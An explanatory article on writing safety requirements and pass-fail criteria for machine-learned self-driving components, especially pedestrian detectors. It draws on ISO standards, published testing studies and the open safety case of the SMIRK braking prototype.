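# Safety requirements for self-driving systems trained on road data, and the problem of pass-fail testing

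## Requirements, tests and training data

A self-driving system is a set of sensors and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle. SAE International, an engineering society, grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, the system handles steering and speed together while the driver stays engaged and ready to take control. At Level 4, it drives without human help, but only within limits its makers have set. Such systems rely heavily on machine learning. To recognise pedestrians, for example, engineers collect recordings from the road and fit a mathematical model to them instead of writing out the rules.

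Engineers class self-driving systems as safety-critical, like aircraft controls and nuclear reactors, because a failure can kill. They normally write down what a safety-critical system must do, build it, and then test whether it does it. Training on road recordings disrupts the first step. The recordings show many situations and what someone did or labelled in each, but no document lists what the system must do in all other situations, so testers have no complete requirements to check it against.

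### Requirements and the V model

A requirement states what a system must or must not do, regardless of how the system turns out. For example, an engineer can write that an electric parking brake must not lock the wheels at speed before any part of the brake exists. But this requirement is too loose to test, because it is unclear how fast "at speed" is and whether one locked wheel counts. The engineer could rewrite it, using illustrative figures, to require that above 10 km/h no wheel stops turning for longer than 0.2 seconds on any surface from dry asphalt to ice, so that two people who watch the same test will give the same verdict.

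A specification is a set of requirements precise enough to determine whether a given behaviour is correct. It is complete if it covers every case and partial if it covers only some. The sentence about locked wheels is partial because it leaves open whether the brake must hold the car on a hill.

Engineers usually derive safety requirements from the harms a system could cause. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the main scientific advisory body in the United States, describes the process. Engineers list the hazards, estimate how likely each one is and how badly it could hurt someone, and choose safeguards to reduce the risk to a tolerable level. They then write the safeguards down as safety requirements, together with the tests that will check them. Engineers cannot determine the tolerable level by themselves and have to discuss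 it with companies, regulators and the public.

The V model, named for the shape of its diagram, is the traditional plan for this work. The left arm runs down from the needs of the whole vehicle to the design of single parts, with construction at the bottom. The right arm runs back up through the tests, each level with the requirement it checks. For the parking brake, a low-level requirement might be that the control software ignores the switch when the speed signal reads above 10 km/h, and an engineer checks it at a bench by feeding the software a false speed signal. The requirement about locked wheels is higher up, and its test needs a whole car on a track. Engineers write the pairs early because an error found late costs far more to fix than one found while the requirements are still on paper.

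Verification means checking that a system meets its stated requirements, and validation means checking that those requirements are correct and complete. A system can pass verification but fail validation. For example, parking brake software might ignore the switch above 10 km/h, exactly as its requirements specify, and pass every test. If the foot brake then fails on a motorway and the driver tries the parking brake as a last resort, it won't work. The engineers needed a requirement for slowing the car gently in an emergency, but they had none.

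Requirements also depend on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which a driving system is meant to work. A system built for dry motorways in daylight doesn't have to handle a snowed-in village lane, but it does have to recognise when it is leaving its domain. This can be difficult. The National Academies point out that if the car detects fog with a trained camera model, that model's errors become errors in deciding whether the system should be driving at all.

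### How a driving model learns from examples

To train a pedestrian detector, a team collects camera images, and annotators draw and label a box around every pedestrian. These labelled images are the training set. The model is usually a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, which takes in an image and outputs its own boxes. A formula called the loss function compares these boxes with the annotators' boxes and adds up the errors, such as missed people, lamp posts labelled as people, and boxes in the wrong place. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to lower the total, and repeats this over the training set until the total stops falling.

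A low total loss on the training images proves little by itself, because a model with enough adjustable numbers can nearly memorise them. The National Academies note that even zero loss on these images doesn't guarantee good performance on new ones. So before training begins, the team sets aside some labelled images, called the held-out test set, and scores the finished model on them. For a pedestrian detector, the obvious score is the detection rate, the share of real pedestrians it finds. The team also counts false alarms, because a detector that marked every patch of every image would have a perfect detection rate.

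Holding images out of the training set for testing guards against memorising, but not against a gap that both sets share. The National Academies describe a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to treat background snow as evidence of a bear. If nearly all the bear photographs in a collection contain snow, nearly all the held-out ones will too, and the system will score well despite this flaw. The National Academies therefore want a separate team to draw up its own data requirements and collect its own test data.

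A team can also train a model on recordings of human driving. The input is the sensor data at each moment, and the target is what the driver did with the wheel and pedals. The held-out score measures how closely the model matches the driver, who may have driven well or badly.

The detector is one trained component among many. In the typical design that the National Academies reproduce, the perception stage alone contains eight vision components, and their output goes to separate modules for planning and control. An end-to-end model removes most of this chain and maps sensor input to steering and braking. A tester can check whether a detector marked a pedestrian 30 metres ahead, but an end-to-end model may never produce any intermediate result about pedestrians, so the tester can judge only the car's movement. The National Academies treat a component's training examples as its specification,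 though one that will always be incomplete.

Car makers work with three safety documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when a vehicle's electrical or electronic systems malfunction. It assumes that the intended function is safe, and a detector that misses a pedestrian in low sun has usually not malfunctioned in that sense. The second edition dates from 2018, and the testing company UL, in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), did not expect a third before 2027. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's specification or performance falls short. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety risks from the errors and shortcomings of AI elements in road vehicles. The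 last two are in their first editions, and ISO marks both "to be revised".

### Why the pass mark comes before the measurement

A pass-fail criterion is a rule, fixed before a test, that determines which results count as a pass. Software researchers call it a test oracle. Suppose a team tests its detector on 5,000 held-out pedestrians and the detector finds 4,900 of them, a detection rate of 98%. The detector passes if the rule requires at least 97% and fails if it requires at least 99%. Without a rule, the team can report the detection rate but cannot say whether the detector passed.

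The order matters because a team that already has the result can always set a threshold just below it. A team can also adjust the outcome by changing which cases count, often without any dishonesty. Suppose 600 of the 5,000 pedestrians were partly hidden behind parked cars, and 80 of the 100 misses were among them. Someone argues, with some reason, that no camera could have detected those 600, and drops them from the test. The detector now finds 4,380 out of 4,400, or 99.5%, and passes the stricter rule with no change to its code. The team could have defended either choice if it had decided before the test whether to count hidden pedestrians. If it decides afterwards, nobody can tell whether the result prompted the argument for excluding them.

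An accuracy target set before testing can still be wrong. The National Academies describe how designers can set one for a trained component. They plot accuracy against the amount of training data, extend the curve, and weigh the cost of more data against the cost of handling the remaining errors elsewhere in the vehicle. The resulting target is set before the final test, but it is based partly on what the model can achieve at an acceptable cost, whereas the parking brake rule was based on what happens to a car when its wheels lock.

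For rare failures, the pass mark has to be statistical. Suppose the system must fail in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters of some kind. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out values of p that make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials with no failures, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

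One failure invalidates the claim unless the test plan allowed for it from the start, and a plan that allows one failure needs about 47,000 trials. A team that extends the test only after a failure on trial 20,000 is choosing its criterion to fit the result.

The trials must be independent. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in under 17 minutes, but those frames show the same few streets in the same light, so they amount to far fewer than 30,000 independent trials. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the system will drive. Strictly, the result applies only to the model that the team tested, so the team has to start counting again from zero after retraining.

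### Faults in existing test methods

*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) reviews published methods for testing self-driving systems against the standards of empirical science. These standards require testers to state their hypotheses about the system, define criteria that leave no room for arbitrary interpretation, and get results that others can reproduce. Many of the methods fall short.

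In this scheme, a test case fixes the starting state of the car under test and the movements of everything around it. The car responds, and an oracle returns "pass" or "fail" for each property, such as avoiding a collision or obeying a traffic light. A test method counts as effective if it finds defects quickly, cheaply and comprehensively, and as valid if its verdicts reflect what it is meant to measure.

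Validity suffers when a test fails a car that had no safe way out, which Li and colleagues call false rejection. Test generators produce such cases in quantity, because they hunt for collisions and the easiest way to get one is to have another vehicle drive into the car. In one method that started other vehicles at random and ran them at constant speed, those vehicles were to blame for all 1,109 collisions. Researchers who went by hand through 192 collisions from a tool called AV-Fuzzer put 151 of them down to the other vehicles. On the Carla Leaderboard, a ranking of driving software in simulation, the figure was 25 out of 104. (That last count comes from an earlier paper by the same group; the other two come from other teams.)

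The opposite error is false acceptance, where a car passes a test without showing that it can drive safely. Li and colleagues give the example of a car merging onto a main road. Both vehicles hold the same constant speed, and they can collide only if both are within 5 metres of the merge point at the same moment. If their distances from that point differ by more than 10 metres, they miss each other even if the merging car does not react, so a pass may be due to luck. A car that reaches a green light without having to change speed has also shown nothing. Li and colleagues make the same criticism of much of the industry's evidence in incidents per mile, which may come largely from roads where nothing difficult happened. A car can also pass any collision test by refusing to move, so the criteria have to include progress.

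Their remedy is to calculate the pass mark from the physics of the car before the test begins. They consider only situations where the car must give way to one arriving vehicle, with a stationary vehicle somewhere beyond the crossing or merge point. Going first is safe only if the car can reach that point before the arriving vehicle does, and can then brake before it hits the stationary one. Suppose, again for illustration, that the car needs 4 seconds to get there and the other vehicle approaches at a speed limit of 15 metres per second. The arriving vehicle then has to start at least 60 metres away, and if it starts any closer, the car must wait. The hardest test that a competent car can still pass by going first has the arriving vehicle start just beyond that limit.

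Testers of machinery like such hardest cases because a machine that passes them should also pass easier ones, which saves work. Li and colleagues call an autopilot "rational" if this is true of it, and they checked eight openly available autopilots in simulation. Four were modular (Apollo, Autoware, Carla and LGSVL) and four were end-to-end models (InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive). Five of the eight passed a hard case and then failed an easier one. Apollo was the only modular system among the five, with such failures in 3.9% of its lane-change tests. All four end-to-end models had them, at rates between 1.7% and 7.3% in the kinds of situation where they occurred. LMDrive also merged ahead of a vehicle 35 metres away, but waited when the testers added a second vehicle behind the first, 45 metres away, which should have made no difference.

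Another common shortcut is to assume that a car that completes a manoeuvre safely would also do so if it started from any point along the way. Li and colleagues call this property "determinacy". Seven of the eight autopilots lacked it for plain braking, and all eight lacked it for acceleration. To stop from 27.5 metres per second, Apollo needed 26 metres more when it began braking at that speed than when it had begun at 30 and slowed to 27.5, so a safe stop from 30 does not assure a safe stop from 27.5.

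Li and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are impossible unless developers design autopilots to be testable. This goes further than their evidence, which comes from testing open software in a simulator, in four kinds of situation. Commercial systems may behave more regularly, though their makers would have to show it. Li and colleagues also count a test as fair only if all other road users obey the rules. That makes sense for assigning blame but is too narrow for safety, because real drivers run stop signs, and the scope of ISO 21448 includes foreseeable misuse by other road users.

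When an autopilot can fail an easier case after passing a harder one, passing a few well-chosen tests doesn't show that it would pass the rest, and the tester has to fall back on sampling. The 3/n rule doesn't assume that the autopilot behaves regularly, but it requires a great many trials. Li and colleagues put the failure rate that a self-driving system needs to achieve at around 10⁻⁸ per hour of operation. Under the 3/n rule, showing that takes about 300 million hours without a failure, or more than three years of round-the-clock driving by 10,000 cars, with no changes to their software during that time.

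## A pedestrian detector: why examples are not a specification

Testers have to sample on that scale when they cannot use the tests they ran to infer the results of those they did not. For ordinary software, written requirements support some of these inferences. If a rule covers every speed above 10 km/h and an engineer can see that the code follows it, nobody needs to test every speed. A pedestrian detector is trained on labelled images without such a rule, and engineers disagree about whether those images can serve as requirements.

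### Training data in place of requirements

Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, tried to fit a machine learning system into the V model and put question marks on the diagram where the requirements should be. The learning software is only a framework, and the same code could be trained to detect dogs instead. The training set makes it a pedestrian detector, so the training set is in effect the requirements. The rules the model learns from it serve as the design.

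In the V model, a tester can find out why a test exists by tracing it back to a written requirement. For a pedestrian detector, the tester can trace it back only to a collection of images, and somebody has to judge whether that collection is complete.

Suppose a training set contains a million pedestrians, 200 of whom use wheelchairs (these figures are invented). A detector that has learned to recognise pedestrians by their walking on two legs gets those 200 wrong, but they are only 0.02% of the total, so training does little to correct the error. If the held-out test set comes from the same recordings, about one in 5,000 of its pedestrians uses a wheelchair. The detector can then miss every wheelchair user and still detect 99.98% of pedestrians.

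Someone who had never seen a wheelchair would still recognise the person sitting in it. Koopman and Wagner warn against expecting this of a model, because it may respond differently to things that people perceive as "almost the same". They reproduce other researchers' pictures in which a network stops recognising a car or a bus after a change so slight that the pictures show it magnified. Engineers also can't easily look up which rule the model has learned, because the rule exists only as many numerical weights.

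A team could write requirements for the data, such as set numbers of pedestrians at night, in the rain and in wheelchairs, but these are also a list of examples and cover only the cases somebody thought of. A list that includes wheelchairs may still omit people on crutches, people lying in the road and two people carrying a sofa. Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020), in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*, observe that engineers usually list the relevant road users by example (cars, bikes, pedestrians, wheelchairs "and so on") and ask when such a list is complete enough. One of their examples is pedestrians in face masks, which became common that year. A training set recorded in Europe a year earlier would have contained hardly any.

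Correcting the data can introduce new errors. Suppose the team adds 20,000 images of wheelchair users and trains again. Retraining can change every number in the model, so the new detector may find wheelchair users but miss people with umbrellas whom the old one found. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) uses an existing label for this, "Change Anything Change Everything". An engineer who changes one threshold in the parking brake software can trace which functions use it and retest those, but after retraining, the team has to validate the whole detector again, along with whatever depends on it.

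Validation by driving takes a very long time. Koopman and Wagner use the example of New York's 13,437 medallion taxis, which together cover about 941 million miles a year. The taxis had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. By the same 3/n rule, a self-driving fleet would have to drive 401 million miles without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A test fleet as large as the city's would need about five months to do this after each correction to the training set, and Koopman and Wagner call even that distance optimistic. A team can rerun its held-out images in hours, but this checks the new detector only on the kinds of pedestrian the images contain.

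The same test can give different results on two runs, even if the system hasn't been retrained. Koopman and Wagner give the example of a path planner that generates candidate routes at random and picks the one with the best score. On a bench, an engineer can fix the random numbers and reproduce a run. In a whole vehicle, small differences at the start lead to different behaviour, and they consider exact repetition essentially impossible in some real systems. The pass-fail criterion therefore has to be a range of acceptable outcomes rather than a single correct path past the wheelchair user. It could accept, for instance, every path that leaves at least 1.5 metres of space at no more than 30 km/h. One passing run isn't enough, since the next may fall outside that range. Somebody also has to choose the 1.5 metres separately, because the training images don't contain that figure. Koopman and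 Wagner take this approach when they propose a conventionally programmed monitor to keep the car within a safety envelope.

### Why "pedestrian" has no complete definition

A team could avoid much of this if it could completely define what a pedestrian is. Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that it can't. A car drives in a world that people have arranged, so it has to recognise human categories. Salay and Czarnecki cite psychological evidence that rules only partly capture such categories, and that people also rely on examples.

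"Pedestrian" is hard to define in words because each amendment to the definition settles only the case that prompted it. "A person on foot" leaves out wheelchair users. "A person outside a vehicle" depends on whether a wheelchair, a child's scooter or a skateboard is a vehicle. "Any person on or near the road" includes cyclists and people leaning out of parked vans, and it still doesn't define "person" at the level of pixels.

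Marko and colleagues reach the same difficulty by starting from the car's behaviour. They suggest that a perception system should detect everything that affects a control decision and nothing else. They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, which did not identify a bicycle as something it was about to hit until just before impact. The training data implicitly specifies this requirement, but neither is mathematically precise, and the researchers see no clear way to make either precise.

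Salay and Czarnecki argue that a training set cannot replace a specification. A specification can cover infinitely many inputs, including ones nobody has seen, whereas a training set gives the answer only for the images in it. If the set contains no wheelchair users, the rules "is a person" and "walks on two legs" give the same answer for every image, so the set provides no basis for choosing between them.

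Defending training data as a specification requires an assumption, which the National Academies state openly, that an input between training examples should get a response between their labels. This is plausible for a pedestrian in a slightly darker coat. For the wheelchair user, it is unclear which training examples are most similar. They might be seated people, whom the annotators labelled as pedestrians, or cyclists, whom the annotators labelled as something else.

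### How many ISO 26262 methods survive

Salay and Czarnecki went through the 83 methods listed in the software part of ISO 26262 to see how the lack of a specification affects them. They scored two groups of methods, testing and verification. Testing means running the software. They use "verification" more narrowly than usual, to mean examining a design or its code by walking through it, inspecting it or proving things about it. They judged whether each method would still be usable without a specification, and whether it would be usable if nobody could read the implementation. They count neural networks as unreadable because the numbers inside one don't correspond to concepts that a reviewer knows.

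| Situation | Verification methods left | Testing methods left |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, readable implementation | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Specification, unreadable implementation | 0.26 | 0.97 |

These are weighted shares. ISO 26262 grades safety requirements from A (lowest risk) to D (highest), and for each grade it recommends a method, highly recommends it or makes no recommendation. For a grade a, the score is

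S(a) = Σ C(m) × R(m, a) / Σ R(m, a)

where the sums run over all methods m in the group. R is 1 for a recommended method and 2 for a highly recommended one, and C is 1 if the method is still usable and 0 if it isn't. The table gives the average over the four grades, which hardly differ from one another.

The standard's list of ways to handle errors shows the effect of the weights, although it is not one of the groups in the table. At grade C, the standard highly recommends one method and recommends three others, so the weights add up to 5. At grade D, a second method, running independent systems in parallel, becomes highly recommended, which raises the total to 6. If engineers could no longer use parallel systems, the score would be 4/5 = 0.80 at grade C and 4/6 = 0.67 at grade D.

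Without a specification, about half of the tests and half of the verification methods become unusable, even when reviewers can read the code. The rest remain usable partly because people know what a pedestrian looks like, so a reviewer reading the code can spot bad logic without a document to compare it with. If there is a specification but the model is unreadable, nearly all the tests remain usable, but about three quarters of the verification methods do not.

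A neural network pedestrian detector has neither a complete specification nor a readable implementation. The table has no row for this combination, but it does set an upper limit. A method that works when both are missing must also work when only one is missing, so at most 0.26 of verification and 0.52 of testing can remain. The true figure for testing is probably close to 0.52, because so few of the tests depend on reading the code.

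The scores also measure recommendations, not safety. A highly recommended method counts twice as much as a recommended one, regardless of how many faults each finds. Two researchers made a yes-or-no judgement of whether each method was "usable", and the methods in the 2011 edition were written for programmed software. A usable test can still mislead, because an unreadable detector may pass for the wrong reason, like the bear classifier that relied on snow. Salay and Czarnecki recognise this and want to add a rule that engineers must establish why a test passed or failed, which again requires some ability to read the model.

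### Partial specifications

Salay and Czarnecki do not conclude that engineers should give up on writing requirements for trained components. They ask for the strongest partial specification the team can write, together with written requirements for the data. Let F be the detector, I an input image and F(I) its answer, yes or no. A partial specification consists of a precondition, which picks out the inputs that a rule is about, and a postcondition, which restricts the answer:

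for every I: if I satisfies pre, then (I, F(I)) satisfies post.

The specification becomes complete only when the rules leave exactly one permitted answer for every legal input.

For a detector that answers yes or no, the rules can take the form of sufficient and necessary conditions. Meeting a sufficient condition is enough to make something a pedestrian. Salay and Czarnecki's example is an object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, suitably connected and standing up. A necessary condition is one that every pedestrian meets, and their example is being less than 8 feet (2.44 metres) tall. Applied to a few objects, the two conditions give these results:

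| Object | Two legs, two arms, torso, head, standing | Under 8 feet | Answer required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing adult | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Street lamp | no | no | not a pedestrian |
| Wheelchair user | no | yes | none |
| Fire hydrant | no | yes | none |
| Shop mannequin | yes | yes | pedestrian |
| Performer on tall stilts | yes | no | both |

The rules misclassify the mannequin and give contradictory results for the performer. Salay and Czarnecki allow for exceptions by claiming only that the conditions are highly likely to hold, and they suggest further rules about context, for example that someone in a shop window may be a mannequin. The wheelchair user is a more serious problem. The training set had almost no examples like her, and the rules don't cover her either, so a detector that misses her violates neither condition.

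A team can still use the conditions to look for mislabelled images, generate new examples or check the detector's output as the car drives. In one arrangement that Salay and Czarnecki describe, a simple rule takes over whenever the detector reports a pedestrian with low confidence, and treats any object under 8 feet tall as a pedestrian. This protects a wheelchair user the detector was unsure about, but not one it confidently mistook for something else.

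Another kind of rule is an invariant, which requires the output to stay the same when the input changes in a particular way. If g is the change, the rule is F(g(I)) = F(I) for every image I. The detector should still recognize a pedestrian if we add snow, dim the light, or shift the image one pixel to the right. Such rules are attractive because testers can apply them to a trained model without first defining "pedestrian".

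Taken literally, though, the one-pixel rule requires a detector to give every image the same answer. Shifting an image 1,920 pixels wide by one pixel 1,920 times moves everything out of the frame and leaves it blank. The answer may not change at any step, so every image must get the same answer as a blank one. The rule therefore needs a precondition that the person is still visible, and checking this requires a way to tell where the person is. The snow rule has the same problem once the snow is thick enough to hide the person. Invariants also test only for consistency, so a detector that always answers "no" satisfies them.

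The rule about legs has a deeper fault, which Salay and Czarnecki call the grounding problem. They can state in formal logic that a pedestrian has two different legs, two different arms, a torso and a head, all connected. But a camera delivers pixels, so a program must find the legs in them before it can check the formula. The formula defines "pedestrian" using four terms that are themselves undefined. "Leg" is as hard to define as "pedestrian", given trousers, skirts, crutches and prostheses.

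They suggest describing the body in a form closer to the image, such as a wire frame of joints and limbs that a program can try to fit to the pixels. People can read such a model and see roughly which shapes it permits. Researchers have detected pedestrians with such models, but they trained the models partly on examples, so the specification still depends partly on examples. Height mostly avoids this problem because a sensor can measure it, provided the system can tell where one object ends and the next begins.

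### Programming what can be specified

That contrast leads to Salay and Czarnecki's strictest proposal. Before development begins, the team must assess whether it can specify a safety requirement completely. If it can, and a programmed component would be acceptable, it must program the component rather than train it. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" fails this assessment, but Salay and Czarnecki think "Detect obstacles within 10 metres" passes, because lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), radar and conventional signal processing can find an obstacle without identifying it.

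The requirement about obstacles is also stronger than the one about pedestrians, since every pedestrian is an obstacle. A car that stops for all obstacles stops for the wheelchair user, whatever its training set contained. The team can therefore give the safety function to the programmed component and use the trained detector for tasks that require knowing that something is a person.

"Obstacle" is easier to define than "pedestrian", but it still needs a definition. A requirement that covered all solid matter would make the car brake for a drifting plastic bag. One limited to objects above a certain size and height would be precise, but somebody would have to choose those limits, and a person lying on the road might fall below the height limit. Even a complete specification doesn't guarantee that the sensors meet it. Its advantage is that people can argue about a height in centimetres before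 a crash, and a tester can check it afterwards.

Some decisions depend on what kind of obstacle the car has detected. Salay and Czarnecki mention a car that can no longer avoid hitting one of two obstacles and must identify which is a person. More commonly, the car must classify an obstacle to predict how it will move. A bollard stays where it is and a rolling ball follows simple physics, but a pedestrian may turn round, so the car should leave them more room. The rule shrinks the part of the system that nobody can specify, but that part still includes the pedestrian detector.

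### Data as the specification

Kuwajima and colleagues, who work for the car parts maker DENSO, accept that trained models lack requirements and propose to supply them as data. Normally a team draws its test images from the same pool as its training images, and nobody knows how well that pool matches the roads where the car will drive. Kuwajima and colleagues would instead have the developer and customer first agree which conditions the test data must reflect and in what proportions. The agreed test data becomes the requirements specification. The developer then builds training data that enables the model to pass the test, and that training data serves as a large part of the design specification.

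In the example, 40% of the test data shows fine days, 30% fine nights, 20% rainy days and 10% rainy nights. Each condition has its own required results. For instance, the detector may mistake 10% of pedestrians for vehicles by day and 15% by night. These numbers only illustrate the format, and a detector with such high error rates would not be used on the road.

The proposal sets the pass mark before the measurement. It can also expose a gap that training and test data would share if they came from the same pool. Later, the maker can detect changes in the traffic by comparing new recordings with what the two sides agreed.

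A required result that accepts a share of misses fits poorly with the older standard, ISO 26262. As Salay and Czarnecki read it, the standard allows hardware a very low rate of random failures but treats every failed software test as serious, because engineers can in principle remove any software error on a known input. Accepting some misses treats the detector like hardware, although its errors aren't random in the way a resistor's failures are, and it may miss the same wheelchair user every time.

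The proposal only partly resolves the regress, as the pedestrian in a wheelchair shows. She can appear in any of the four conditions, but none of them specifies wheelchair use. If one pedestrian in 5,000 uses a wheelchair, a detector can meet every required percentage and still miss all wheelchair users. The team can add wheelchair use as another attribute, alongside weather and time of day, but only once somebody has thought of it. Kuwajima and colleagues point to a catalogue of 1,469 known hazards for computer vision that could help. Each added attribute multiplies the number of combinations. Three kinds of weather, two times of day and six kinds of place make 36 conditions, and adding ten yes-or-no attributes makes 36,864.

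They checked whether each of four weaknesses of machine learning would make it impossible to measure any of the 366 quantities in an international software quality standard. Only 20 of the 1,464 combinations caused problems, but these included the number of incorrect functions, a very basic measure of quality. They concede that for automatic braking, pedestrians vary too much (young, old, with bags, with umbrellas) to define the pedestrian detection function without ambiguity.

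The 2025 National Academies report makes a similar argument on a larger scale. It repeats in its research agenda that "ML components are specified by their training data", and concludes that safety engineers must set requirements for data collection and quality. Designers would divide the operational design domain into scenarios and state how much data each trained component needs and along which dimensions that data must vary. They would require lower error rates where errors do more harm, so that a good average could not make up for failures in rare cases. Several teams would write requirements independently, and close agreement between them would count as evidence that the requirements are valid.

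Independent teams are a check on the regress, since one team may think of wheelchair users when another doesn't. But teams that have the same training and work near the same kind of streets may agree because they have all overlooked the same kinds of pedestrians.

The National Academies want each trained component to have a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike anything in training. This is meant to catch the cases that everybody forgets. According to their report, it may fail because networks learn only the features they need for their task. A network that learned to separate pedestrians from lamp posts without using wheels may have no internal feature that marks a wheelchair as new. The report also says that nobody can check, before deployment, the assumption that the data varies in every way that matters. Better tools for specifying data requirements are first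 on its list of research gaps.

Data requirements can also start from the detector's purpose. Rob Ashmore, a researcher at the British defence laboratory Dstl, works through an aviation example in the University of York's *The importance of intent* (2019). Thrust reversers, which slow an aircraft by turning a jet engine's thrust forwards, should be available only when the aircraft is on the ground. A simple design uses a switch on each main undercarriage leg and requires both to register weight. The requirement is meant to hold even when a switch is broken, so the engineers add a condition that relies on one switch and a spinning wheel. It is also meant to hold in a crosswind, when the aircraft may land on one leg, and in rain, when the wheels may slide without turning. Ashmore suggests using a requirement's purpose to identify such cases, then asking how the training data represents each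 one and how the tests address it.

The purpose of a pedestrian detector is to keep the car from hitting people. A team that starts from this purpose will soon list people who sit, crawl, lie down or ride on someone's shoulders, even if they don't fit a definition of "pedestrian" or appear in the recordings. Like Ashmore's list, this one has no natural end, so the regress remains. But reviewers can read a list of fifty kinds of people in an afternoon and notice who is missing, which they can't do with a million images. The list is a partial specification that lets the team count misses separately for each kind of person on it. If the detector misses 30 of 1,000 wheelchair users, the team can see that result instead of only an overall average, although the list doesn't define how many misses are too many.

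## A pedestrian braking system with written pass marks

The developers of SMIRK, an emergency braking system for pedestrians, decided how many misses are too many. SMIRK is a Swedish research prototype that runs only in a simulator. It is a Level 1 system, which means it helps with a single task, in this case braking, and leaves the rest to the driver. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published SMIRK's requirements, code, images and test results, along with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. They believe it is the first fully open safety case for a trained component in a driver assistance system.

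### From the hazard to the detector

A radar tracks objects ahead and calculates how long the car would take to hit each one if neither changed speed or direction. When this time falls below 4 seconds, SMIRK passes the latest camera image to a trained pedestrian detector. The detector is a standard neural network called YOLOv5, with about 7.5 million parameters.

If the detector reports a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object looks like anything in the training set. This network, an autoencoder, compresses the part of the image around the object and then tries to rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar things less accurately than familiar ones, so if the copy differs greatly from the original, SMIRK treats the object as an anomaly and doesn't brake. Otherwise, SMIRK makes a last check against a few programmed rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, before it brakes at full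 force. Borg and colleagues call the anomaly check and the rules a "safety cage".

The requirements began with a workshop that identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could easily be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might instead brake for something that isn't a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance of counteracting it.

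One system requirement covers both hazards. SMIRK must brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The team split this into two requirements for the detector. It must identify pedestrians whenever the radar estimates less than 4 seconds to collision, and it must reject false alarms that don't resemble the training data. The second requirement is narrower than the hazard because it doesn't cover false alarms that closely resemble the training data, such as a life-size photograph of a pedestrian on a bus shelter.

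The team then put numbers on what the detector must do:

| Requirement on the detector | Where the number came from |
|---|---|
| 93% accuracy within 80 m | An example in the University of York's guide to safety cases for machine learning |
| No more than 7% of pedestrians missed within 50 m | Inspired by an earlier study with some of the same authors |
| False alarms in no more than 0.1% of images within 80 m | The same study |
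| In 99% of runs of five successive images, no more than one miss within 80 m | Adapted from a study of pedestrian detection at crossings |
| Position correct to within 50 cm, up to 80 m away | Adapted from the same study of crossings |
| At least 10 images processed per second | Faster processing would hardly shorten the stopping distance |

Like the parking brake rule, the 4-second limit has a basis in physics. It came from an existing pedestrian detection system, and Borg and colleagues checked it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. At SMIRK's top speed of 70 km/h, or 19.4 metres per second, a car travels about 78 metres in 4 seconds, which fits the 80 metres in the table. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared, a plausible figure for dry asphalt, stops from that speed in about 24 metres.

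The 93% has no such basis. Borg and colleagues took it from the York guide and checked it in a feasibility study and later in the system tests. These checks show that the mark is workable in their simulator, but no calculation connects it to how many people a car would hit if it only just met the mark.

The limit on misses is 70 times as loose as the limit on false alarms. This fits the workshop's view that a driver can correct a miss but not a ghost braking, though the team didn't derive either number from that view. The looser limit depends on a driver who is watching the road. In a Level 4 car nobody would be there to brake, so a 7% limit on misses would be much harder to defend.

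What counts as a detection also depends on the team's judgement. The area shared by the detector's box and the true box must be at least half the total area the two cover. The team chose this minimum after discussing example pictures. The detector also gives each box a confidence between 0 and 1, and SMIRK ignores boxes below 0.448. The team chose that threshold so that false alarms on its development images came to 0.1%, the required limit.

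Four more requirements have no numbers. The detector must perform as required throughout the operational design domain, and it must identify pedestrians in any upright pose, of any size and of any appearance. Reviewers noticed that the last two were missing when they formally inspected the requirements document, and added them. The pose requirement is deliberately limited to upright poses because SMIRK is not designed for people who sit or lie on the road. Wheelchair users are sitting, so SMIRK could miss all of them and still meet its requirements.

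### Requirements on the images

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for the images, under four headings: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images must show pedestrians at every distance from 10 to 100 metres, from every angle, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. Some pedestrians must be partly hidden. No labelled box may be more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. The team adapted many of these requirements from the study of crossings, removing the word "sufficient" because a tester can't check it.

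A matrix shows which data requirements support each requirement on the detector. It lists none for the rule about five successive images. All 20 data requirements concern what the images contain, not how the detector's errors follow one another in time.

The simulator's catalogue contains eight human figures: four men, three women and a boy. Borg and colleagues compared this mix with Swedish accident statistics, in which people under 20 account for 27% of pedestrian accidents but 12% of deadly ones. They aimed for a mix close to that in deadly accidents, with extra women for fairness, so 12.5% of the figures are children. Matching all accidents instead would have more than doubled that share.

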